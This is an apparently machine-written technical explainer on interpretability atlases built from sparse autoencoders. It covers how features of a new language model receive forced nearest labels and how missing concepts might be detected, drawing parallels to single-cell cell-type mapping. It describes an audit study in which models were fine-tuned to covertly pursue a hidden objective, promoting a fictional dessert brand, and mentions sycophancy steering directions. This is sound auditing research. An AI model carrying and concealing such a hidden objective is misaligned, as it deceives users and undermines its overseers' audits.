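# Detecting concepts that a reference interpretability atlas lacks when a new model is mapped onto it

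## What an interpretability atlas is and why every feature gets a label

An interpretability atlas is a library of labelled features extracted from previously studied language models. When a new model appears, researchers fit a map between its internal states and the atlas so that they can use the atlas's labels to describe the new model without studying it from scratch. But the map gives each feature of the new model the label of the nearest atlas entry, even when nothing in the atlas corresponds to that feature. Biologists have dealt with the same problem for years when matching newly measured cells to catalogues of known cell types.

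### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, in which an activation holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

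A single position in the vector usually responds to many unrelated inputs. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives beginners the usual explanation, called superposition. A model often needs to represent more features than it has positions. It can fit them in by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers in the vector, and letting the directions overlap a little.

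A feature is such a direction, active on a recognisable kind of input, for example chess commentary. A concept is what people take the feature to stand for. Anyone with access to the model can measure the direction, but saying that it stands for chess is an interpretation, which can be wrong even when the measurement is right.

The standard tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), it encodes an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and then decodes the result:

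$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, typically many more entries than $\mathbf{h}$ has. The function $f$ sets most of them to zero, in some designs by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each remaining $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active, and the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the training loss has two competing terms, one rewarding accurate reconstruction and the other rewarding the use of few features.

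Researchers often measure the accuracy of the reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that always equals the average has an FVU of 1. The residual, $\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$, is what the reconstruction misses, and in practice it is never zero. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE on each of four models with about a billion parameters. These SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance on average, an FVU of about 0.17. Wu and Che's dictionary, which four larger models share, has FVUs between 0.31 and 0.53 on those models.

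An SAE produces numbered features without names. To name one, software collects passages on which the feature is strongly active and asks a language model what they have in common. Hussein and colleagues show the labels for 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A large share of these labels concern programming. Two labels from the same collection are "Chess-related terminology and figures" and "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences". A thorough pipeline then tests whether the label predicts the feature's activity on passages not used to write it. Even so, Wu and Che treat automatic labels as hypotheses, because a label can be too broad, reflect a superficial cue, or be attached to a feature that responds to several things.

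### Why researchers want an atlas

All of this work applies to only one model, and usually to only one layer of it. Each new model needs a new SAE, new descriptions and new checks. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) calls this repeated work a "transparency tax" and notes that the usual pipeline processes billions of tokens each time.

An interpretability atlas is a fixed, labelled dictionary of features learned from one or more models, called its reference panel. Each labelled feature is an atlas entry. The atlas can be reused, so the work of building it is spread across models. To attach a new model, researchers only need to fit a map between its activations and the unchanged atlas. Puri and colleagues did this with a million short text sequences (about 30 million tokens), half of them held back for evaluation, and estimated that it reduced the work by one to two orders of magnitude.

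An atlas also lets an auditor compare several models directly by checking how strongly each one uses the same entry. Separate SAE dictionaries do not allow this, because feature 512 of one SAE has no relation to feature 512 of another.

Both benefits depend on the models having learned largely the same features. Puri and colleagues support this assumption with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks converge on similar internal structures as they grow. Ognev and colleagues note that the extent of this convergence is disputed, and claim only that a shared dictionary works for the models they tested. Attachment can succeed without complete convergence, but the atlas has no correct label for anything the new model has learned that the panel did not.

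### How a forced label arises

Suppose an atlas has three entries, labelled "chess notation", "baking recipes" and "legal contracts". The new model has a feature that is active on knitting patterns, which contain strings of abbreviations such as "k2, p2, yo". After attaching the model to the atlas, we can compare the feature's direction with each entry's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

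| Atlas entry | Similarity to the new feature |
|---|---|
| Chess notation | 0.31 |
| Baking recipes | 0.24 |
| Legal contracts | 0.19 |

The plain rule takes the largest value, so the knitting feature receives the label "chess notation". This is a forced label, meaning that the feature has it only because no better one was available. Both kinds of text consist of terse codes, which makes the label plausible and the mistake harder to notice. A real chess feature with a similarity of 0.91 would receive the same label, so a reader couldn't tell the two apart from a list of labels.

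The rule cannot prevent this, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest member, however small. Converting the similarities into probabilities does not help either. Suppose the software multiplies them by 20 and applies a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The three entries then get 75, 18 and 7 percent, and the knitting feature looks like a fairly confident case of chess notation. The softmax splits all the probability among the three entries, with no option for "none of these". A larger atlas would have fewer gaps, but the rule would still label any feature that fell into one.

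Atlas entries can also be forced onto a model. Wu and Che attach a new model by fitting one direction in its activations for each atlas entry, so every entry gets a direction whether or not the model uses it. They therefore record how strongly the model supports each entry, and do not count an entry as evidence about the model merely because it is active on a prompt.

Published matches between real models show that labels can fit to different degrees. Puri and colleagues searched three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for the features closest to the atlas entry on dreams. In one version, the passage they print for the best match describes a traveller who dozes off and wakes as the plane lands. This is close enough to dreaming that the label would be adequate for many purposes, but we can't tell from one passage whether the feature concerns dreams, sleep or waking up.

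The features that have no counterpart in the atlas may be the ones that matter most to an auditor. Wu and Che tested this case by fine-tuning two models to pursue hidden objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. No model in the reference panel had this objective, and the feature for it appeared in the residual, the part that the atlas could not reconstruct. An atlas learned from general web text presumably has an entry for desserts. If an auditor had labeled the feature with that nearest entry instead, the label would have seemed accurate and harmless, even though the feature was there to advertise a product.

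The label would also have misdirected the diagnosis. Wu and Che write that an auditor needs to know whether a behaviour is generic, shared across a family of models or specific to the model being audited, because each case calls for a different fix. An atlas label suggests that the panel has the feature too. Without a label, the auditor would at least have had to read the passages. But somebody has to interpret each unlabelled feature by hand, so a method that withheld every doubtful label would bring back the work that the atlas was meant to remove.

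### The same problem in single-cell genomics

Cells in one body carry nearly the same genes but use them differently, and the pattern of use shows each cell's type. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this pattern by counting the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The result is a table of genes by cells, and one experiment routinely covers hundreds of thousands of cells.

Biologists at first used software to group similar cells, then named the groups by hand. This is slow and makes results hard to reproduce, according to *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* (Lähnemann, Köster and colleagues, 2020). To address this, a laboratory can map its new cells, called the query, onto a labelled reference such as the Human Cell Atlas. In the basic method, each query cell gets the reference type that its profile resembles most, as described in *Assigning cell types with SingleR*,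 a guide from Bioconductor, an open-source project for genomic software.

The program, SingleR, correlates a query cell's gene activity with that of every reference cell of a given type. It scores each type by a high quantile of these correlations, by default the 80th percentile, and assigns the cell the highest-scoring type. Its manual, *Reference-Based Single-Cell RNA-Seq Annotation* (Aran, Lun and colleagues, 2026), warns that the algorithm "will always assign a label to every cell", including cells whose true type is not in the reference.

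The scores for one pancreas cell in Bioconductor's *Annotation diagnostics* make the point with real data. The cell scores 0.73 for acinar cells, which secrete digestive enzymes, and 0.55 for duct cells, while none of the other seven types exceeds 0.36. The winner is clear. Now imagine a reference that lacks acinar cells. If the remaining scores stayed as they are, the same cell would become a duct cell at 0.55. (In practice they would shift somewhat, because SingleR chooses the genes it compares according to the types in the reference.)

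Kang, Nathan and colleagues (2021) observed such forced labels in *Efficient and precise single-cell reference atlas mapping with Symphony*. Their program, Symphony, places query cells on a frozen reference and assumes that the reference contains every cell state in the query. When they left Kupffer cells, the resident macrophages of the liver, out of the reference, Symphony placed them on the closely related type "Monocyte-Macrophage". When they mapped kidney tumours onto healthy fetal kidney, Symphony placed the tumour cells mainly on the proximal tubule and its direct precursor.

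In the kidney result, the nearest label was useful as a sign of resemblance. Earlier research had already traced this kind of tumour to proximal tubule cells, so the mapping pointed to a plausible origin. But treating the label as the cells' identity would have meant classifying a cancer as healthy tissue. An auditor who learns that an unfamiliar feature lies closest to "desserts" could interpret that label in either way.

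Kang and colleagues also measured how well a cell's distance from the reference indicates that its type is missing, using the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cell of a missing type is farther from the reference than a randomly chosen cell of a known type; guessing gives 0.5. For fibroblasts and other non-immune cells mapped onto a reference of only immune cells, the AUC was 0.997. For individual Kupffer cells, it was 0.633. Obvious omissions were easy to detect, but missing types with a close relative in the reference were hard to detect, and these are also the cases where a wrong label is most believable.

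Programs that label cells can leave a cell "unassigned". SingleR removes a label if its score doesn't stand out enough from the rest, as it did for 38 of 1,064 labels in the pancreas example. Symphony can leave a cell unclassified when its nearest reference cells have conflicting labels. Interpretability atlases also need a way to leave a feature unassigned, and the two fields' terms are similar enough to borrow from one for the other.

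| Single-cell genomics | Interpretability atlas |
|---|---|
| Labelled reference cells | Atlas entries learned from the reference panel |
| Query dataset | New model |
| Query cell | Feature of the new model |
| Cell type | Concept |
| Profile of gene activity | Record of the texts on which a feature is active |
| Batch effect: a difference caused by how laboratories measured the cells | Differences of basis, scale and tokenizer |
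| "Unassigned" | No atlas label |

### Where the comparison breaks

Cell datasets share axes because a gene in the query is the same gene in the reference. SingleR compares only the genes that occur in both datasets, and stops with an error if there are none. Two language models never share axes in this way. The thousandth number in one model's activations does not correspond to the thousandth number in another's, the vectors may differ in length, and the two tokenizers may split the same sentence in different places.

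The models can share inputs, so researchers run both on the same texts, line up the corresponding passages, and check whether a feature in one model is active where a feature in the other is. The result therefore depends on the choice of texts. A cell's profile can be measured whatever other cells the laboratory collects, but a feature for Lunaria Mousse will appear in the comparison only if some passage activates it. Wu and Che fitted their map on neutral text, but to find the planted objectives they had to collect activations from conversations in which those objectives were evident.

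A cell also usually has one type, although Lähnemann and colleagues stress that developing cells pass through intermediate states that don't belong exactly to any type. An activation instead combines many features. Wu and Che recommend allowing 100 to 200 active features per token in an atlas of 65,536 to 131,072 entries. The counterpart of a cell is therefore a single feature, and an activation is more like a mixture of a hundred or more cells measured together.

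This makes a missing concept much harder to see in the overall fit than a fibroblast mapped onto an immune reference, which fits poorly as a whole. As a rough calculation, suppose 150 features contribute equally to an activation and their directions are perpendicular. If the atlas lacks one of them, the FVU on that activation rises by about 1/150, or 0.007. Wu and Che's atlas already leaves an FVU of at least 0.31 on the models it was trained on, so an activation with one missing concept looks almost like any other.

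Finally, unlike cells, which exist before anyone labels them, the features in a dictionary are partly a product of the training run. Ognev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAEs trained on the same model differ in most of their features even when only the random starting point changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that the subspaces spanned by groups of features are more reproducible than the features themselves. So a feature of the new model may lack a counterpart in the atlas because the panel never learned the concept, or because the atlas's dictionary happened to divide the same material into different features.

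## What it means for a concept to be missing from the atlas

A feature such as the one for knitting patterns can seem to be missing from the atlas for five reasons, and each requires a different repair.

| Case | Knitting example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No direction in the reference models | No panel model has a direction that tracks knitting patterns | Add an entry learned from the new model |
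| Gap in the dictionary | A panel model has the direction, but its SAE never learned it | Train a larger or additional dictionary on the panel |
| Different grain | The atlas has only "textile crafts", or separate entries for several stitches | Link the feature to the broader entry or to the group |
| Poor label | An entry active on knitting patterns has the label "abbreviations" | Rewrite the label |
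| Silent texts | No comparison text contains a knitting pattern | Add texts that do |

Some differences between models are real. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports features that only one of two models appears to have. But an auditor has to rule out faults in the atlas and in the comparison before claiming that a difference is real.

Silent texts are the easiest to rule out, because this only requires counting the tokens on which the feature is active. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched features between models by correlating their activations over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. That was enough to show overall similarity, but a feature active once in a million tokens has only about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 30,000. In the 30 million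 tokens that Puri and colleagues used, it would appear about 30 times.

### Predicting the feature twice

A test with two predictors can separate a gap in the dictionary from the absence of a direction. Run the new model and a reference model on the same texts and line up the tokens. Let $y$ be the new feature's activation at a given position, $\mathbf{h}$ the reference model's raw activation there, and $\mathbf{z}$ the atlas codes, meaning the strength of every atlas entry. Then fit two linear predictions of $y$:

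$$\hat{y}_{\text{raw}} = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h} + a_0, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{atlas}} = \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_0$$

We score both by $R^2$ on texts not used for fitting. $R^2$ is 1 minus the fraction of the variance in $y$ that the prediction leaves unexplained. The values below are invented for illustration.

| $R^2$ from raw activations | $R^2$ from atlas codes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
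| 0.85 | 0.15 | The dictionary has a gap |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | Linear prediction finds no counterpart in the reference model |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | The atlas has the information; check its grain and its labels |

The raw activation is the sum of the atlas's reconstruction and the residual, so $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}})$. The reconstruction is a constant plus $W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}$, so the atlas predictor can reproduce the first term exactly by setting $\mathbf{b} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{a}$. If the raw predictor succeeds and a well-fitted atlas predictor fails, the signal must therefore come from the residual.

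This diagnostic follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Anyone who uses it would have to set the cut-offs on known cases. In an atlas of the size Wu and Che recommend, the atlas predictor has 65,536 or more inputs, against about 4,000 for the raw one, so it can fail for lack of data alone. Predicting from $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, which has as many entries as $\mathbf{h}$, is a useful check for this. An SAE sets most values of $y$ to zero, and a linear function cannot reproduce those zeros exactly, so even a true counterpart will score below 1.

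Two published experiments come close to parts of the test. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the raw activation predicted about half of the residual vector and more than 90 percent of its length, so the residual is far from pure noise. They also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, which suggests that a bigger atlas may keep some of the old gaps.

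*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use SAE codes with classifiers that use raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks. It added the SAE classifiers to five standard methods and picked the best method for each task on validation data. An SAE classifier was picked for 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Each SAE classifier used at most 128 codes, so the result does not set an upper limit on how well a classifier using all the codes could do. Still, raw activations probably have a small advantage even for concepts the atlas contains, so only a wide margin in their favor should count as evidence that a concept is missing.

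A nonlinear representation can make both predictors fail. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a group of GPT-2 features arranges the names of the weekdays in a cycle. Suppose a reference model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, and the new feature is 1 on Wednesday and 0 on the other days. If the seven names occur equally often, the feature's variance across them is 6/49. The best linear prediction from the circle's two coordinates has a variance of 2/49, so its $R^2$ is one third, although the position on the circle determines the day exactly.

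The atlas predictor might do better here than the raw one, because an atlas entry switches on only above a threshold and so could pick out a single day. If both fail, a small neural network could serve as a third, nonlinear predictor. Researchers used nonlinear predictors to recover the board from a model of the game Othello before they found a linear representation of it, as *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) recounts. However, a nonlinear predictor may compute the feature itself from other information in the activation, so its success would not show that the reference model had already computed it.

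### Gaps in the dictionary

Leask and colleagues studied dictionary gaps by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations. Because the activations are the same, anything the smaller SAE lacks is missing from its dictionary, not from the model. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature is novel, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represented, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

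Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they classified features by cosine similarity. A feature counts as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below a cut-off. They chose cut-offs of 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs, based on how similarity related to the change in error. Since these values differ, a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another.

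Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 fell below the cut-off for a close match in the 768-feature SAE. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, about half the improvement that the larger SAE achieves.

One of these features is active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the feature is active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29. The larger SAE's error also rises, from 2.23 to 2.52, so these passages are somewhat harder for both to reconstruct. But the increase is twice as large for the smaller SAE, which lacks the feature. The other unmatched features show a similar pattern on average.

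For features that resemble existing ones, Leask and colleagues linked all pairs above the similarity cut-off and swapped each linked group as a whole, removing the old features as they inserted the new ones. This almost always reduced the number of features active at once. By inserting novel features and then swapping the rest, they could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288.

A dictionary can miss far more features than its reconstruction error suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth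 recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

A dictionary can therefore have an FVU of 0.29 and still lack most of the true features. Wu and Che's atlas has an FVU above 0.29 on every model it covers. Real activations differ from the artificial ones in many ways, so the percentages do not apply to them, but a good reconstruction score cannot establish that an atlas is complete.

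### Different grain and holes in entries

When an SAE grows, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found two features in a Gemma SAE for words that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. To detect splits, they predicted the concept from the single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03.

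The same procedure works for an atlas. If both predictors succeed and one entry is enough, the atlas has the concept under some label. If the prediction needs several entries, the atlas has the concept in smaller pieces. If the best entry is active on every knitting pattern but also on sewing instructions, the atlas has only a broader version of the concept.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one. Because training rewards using few features for each input, it favours a large SAE learning "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square" separately.

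Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first to break such combinations into their parts. The meta-SAE decomposed 49,152 directions into 2,304 components, using about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

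The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so its components leave out a good deal of each feature. But the components resembled the features of smaller SAEs. An Einstein feature from a new model could therefore appear to be missing from a small atlas that already contains much of its content.

A subtler problem is absorption, in which an entry's feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma feature that seems to activate on words beginning with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" includes some of the S direction and fills that role instead. When they removed the S component from this second feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

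The cause is again the pressure to use few features. The word "short" always begins with S, so an accurate description would need two active features, but a single merged feature can represent both facts. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, where an absorbing feature is one that fires in place of a broader feature on some tokens. Each overlapped with the broad feature but also fired on inputs outside it, and each took over only about 1 percent of the tokens that the broad feature missed. When features are matched to atlas entries one at a time, a new model's feature for words beginning with S may look new because it misses different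 tokens from the atlas entry, or none, and so correlates imperfectly with it. The atlas predictor is less vulnerable to this error because it can add many entries together.

### Plausible labels

If a single entry predicts the feature well but its label does not fit, the label is probably wrong. The auditor should then read the passages behind the entry, since a good automatic score is weak evidence that a label names anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding the feature directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that even SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, can receive high-scoring explanations.

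### Disagreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random starting point matters. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

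Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and for SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

Suppose the first Pythia SAE were the atlas, and an auditor used the second to study the same model as if it were new. A rule that required a match of 0.7 would flag more than half of the features as missing, even though the model is the same. The raw predictor would give the correct answer, because each feature of the second SAE is, apart from its threshold, a linear function of the activations the predictor uses.

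Other studies found more agreement between SAEs. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of features had a close match between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design, which they found more stable than the current TopK design. Agreement also rises with longer training. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that improves agreement for both designs.

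*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. About 52 percent of features returned in nearly every run, and 10 percent in almost none. Deleting the unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also rarer, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. This should only partly reassure an auditor, because a feature for a hidden objective would also be rare and would contribute little to reconstruction on ordinary text.

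High agreement between SAEs can also be an artefact of a shared random seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may be closer than independent training would produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends publishing stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. An atlas could publish this stability for each entry, so that readers could judge how much a failure to match that entry means.

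### A theory of which features persist

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the model's true features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ "atomic features" from a large fixed set, with sufficiently distinct directions. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this set is essentially unique, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

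Their second theorem, the recovery principle, predicts which atoms a limited dictionary will find. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, the atom must be common compared with all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common ones put together. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder, so it keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones.

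Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. The median match rate for principal components, a standard alternative to SAE features, was 1 percent.

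The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. The feature for words beginning with "a" did. It was active on 88 percent of words beginning with "ap" in an SAE of size 512, 34 percent at size 2,048, and 93 percent at size 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so much of splitting may come from researchers setting the limit on active features too low.

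The two camps' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because in both, common features tend to recur and rare ones tend not to. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had true features by construction and most SAEs still missed them, so disagreement between seeds does not refute the existence of atoms. The fact that common features recur does not prove that atoms exist either, and the tests on embedding models have not yet been repeated on the internal layers of models that generate text.

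If the theory is right, the concepts missing from an atlas will mostly be ones that are rare in the text used to build it, and a larger atlas will add the more common of these first. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered, although simulations recovered many more.

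### A missing representation and a missing concept

Even when both predictors fail, the result shows only that no linear function of one layer's activations tracks the feature on the chosen texts. Another layer might contain the feature. Lan and colleagues point out that many features may not belong to a single layer, so one layer of a model can resemble several layers of another.

A model can also handle a concept without a dedicated direction for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in a Llama model and compared them with all 131,072 features of a dictionary trained jointly on that model and a Qwen model. The closest matches had similarities of 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38, so a nearest-match rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would have classed all three as missing. But they then rebuilt the sycophantic direction in Qwen as a weighted average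 of several shared features. Adding it to Qwen's activations made the model sycophantic in much the same way as Llama, so the dictionary could express sycophancy even though it had no single feature for it.

Whether a reference model has the concept depends partly on its behaviour. If it can explain what "k2, p2, yo" means and continue the row correctly, it can handle knitting patterns, whatever the predictors find. The new model may still differ in having a direction for them, which could make the behaviour easier to detect or steer. Conversely, Chanin and colleagues note that a model does not necessarily use the information a predictor can extract from its activations.

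## Fitting the map from the new model to the atlas

To map a new model onto the atlas, researchers choose which texts to run both models on, how to align their tokens, which layers to compare, and what kind of map to fit. The choice of texts, token alignment, and layers can keep a feature out of the comparison. The choice of map can hide a feature that did enter it, because a flexible map may reproduce a concept the atlas lacks.

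### Choosing the texts

Published methods fit the map on very different amounts of text. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects models to a shared 3,072-dimensional space that has no sparse features or labels of its own. The table compares its fitting data with that of three atlas projects.

| Work | Comparison texts | Amount used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | Sentences from the Pile, a public text collection | 500,000 sentences |
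| Ognev and colleagues | English educational web pages | 3.9 million token positions |
| Kim and colleagues | Web pages, with some instructions, mathematics and code | 100,000 token positions |
| Wu and Che | Neutral documents | 52,622 tokens from 300 documents |

A good average fit needs little text. Kim and colleagues found that 10,000 positions were nearly enough to attach a model. But a sample that small would miss most of the rare features an auditor is looking for, so the fit can stop improving long before the texts include those features.

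Small samples can also make shared features look unique. Ognev and colleagues counted how often each of four models used each entry of a common dictionary. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries seemed unique to one model. When they enlarged the sample to 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still seemed unique, 497 turned out to be shared, and most of the others were now too rare to classify.

### Lining up the tokens

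One tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken handle this by reading both token sequences in parallel. If the next two tokens spell the same text, they form a pair. If not, the program extends whichever side has the shorter text until both sides match. It then keeps the activation at the last token on each side, because by that point each model has read the whole matched passage. This procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 text samples for a Llama and a Qwen model.

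Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models at once. In 93 percent of the matches, every model had a single token, so most of the work was trivial. Only 9 of about 11,500 stretches of text failed to align fully. Seven failed at passages in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, whose characters some tokenizers split into fragments, and the other two failed at 17-digit document identifiers. The program also skips special tokens, which include the markers between turns in a chat. If a new model has a feature that is active only on those markers, the comparison will not include it, however much text the researchers use.

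Kim and colleagues avoid most mismatches by comparing only at points in the text where every source model has a token boundary. Puri and colleagues compare whole sentences without aligning tokens, using the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the sentence. This works for any pair of tokenizers, but it discards where in the sentence each feature was active. A feature for opening quotation marks and one for closing quotation marks would be active in nearly the same sentences, so they would be very hard to tell apart when fitting the map.

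### Choosing the layer

A reasonable first guess is to match layers at similar relative depths in the two models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found, for every text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar activations. These neighbours tended to differ between layers of the same model but to be similar between layers at corresponding depths of two models.

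In the paper's main example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so these layers lie at 31 and 48 percent of the depth. The stages come in largely the same order in both models, but one model may reach a given stage earlier, so several layers around the matching depth are worth trying.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fix a layer in one model and choose the layer of the other whose activations correlate best with it. To compare two layers, their method first finds the most strongly related directions in each. Atlas projects have mostly fixed one depth in advance instead. Wu and Che used 60 percent, while Ognev and colleagues used about 85 percent and got different results at mid-depth.

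Researchers could also compare two layers by model stitching. They would feed one network's activations, through a small trained map, into the later layers of another and test whether the combination still performs its task. But it can perform well even when the layers don't match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small image-recognition networks and found that the combination could be accurate even when the two layers were far apart, provided that the layer supplying the activations came later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that such maps produce activations unlike those the receiving layer normally gets, but which happen to give similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the map to match the activations themselves, not to maximise performance on the task.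 All the maps described below are fitted this way.

### Rotating one space onto the other

The most restrictive common map is a rotation. Let $A_s$ hold the new model's activations, with one row per text and one column per feature, and let $A_c$ hold the atlas codes for the same texts. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$\min_{T}\ \lVert A_sT-A_c\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad TT^\top=I$$

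where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The constraint means that $T$ may rotate or reflect the new model's space and place it inside the larger atlas space, but may not stretch or shrink any direction. Expanding the square gives

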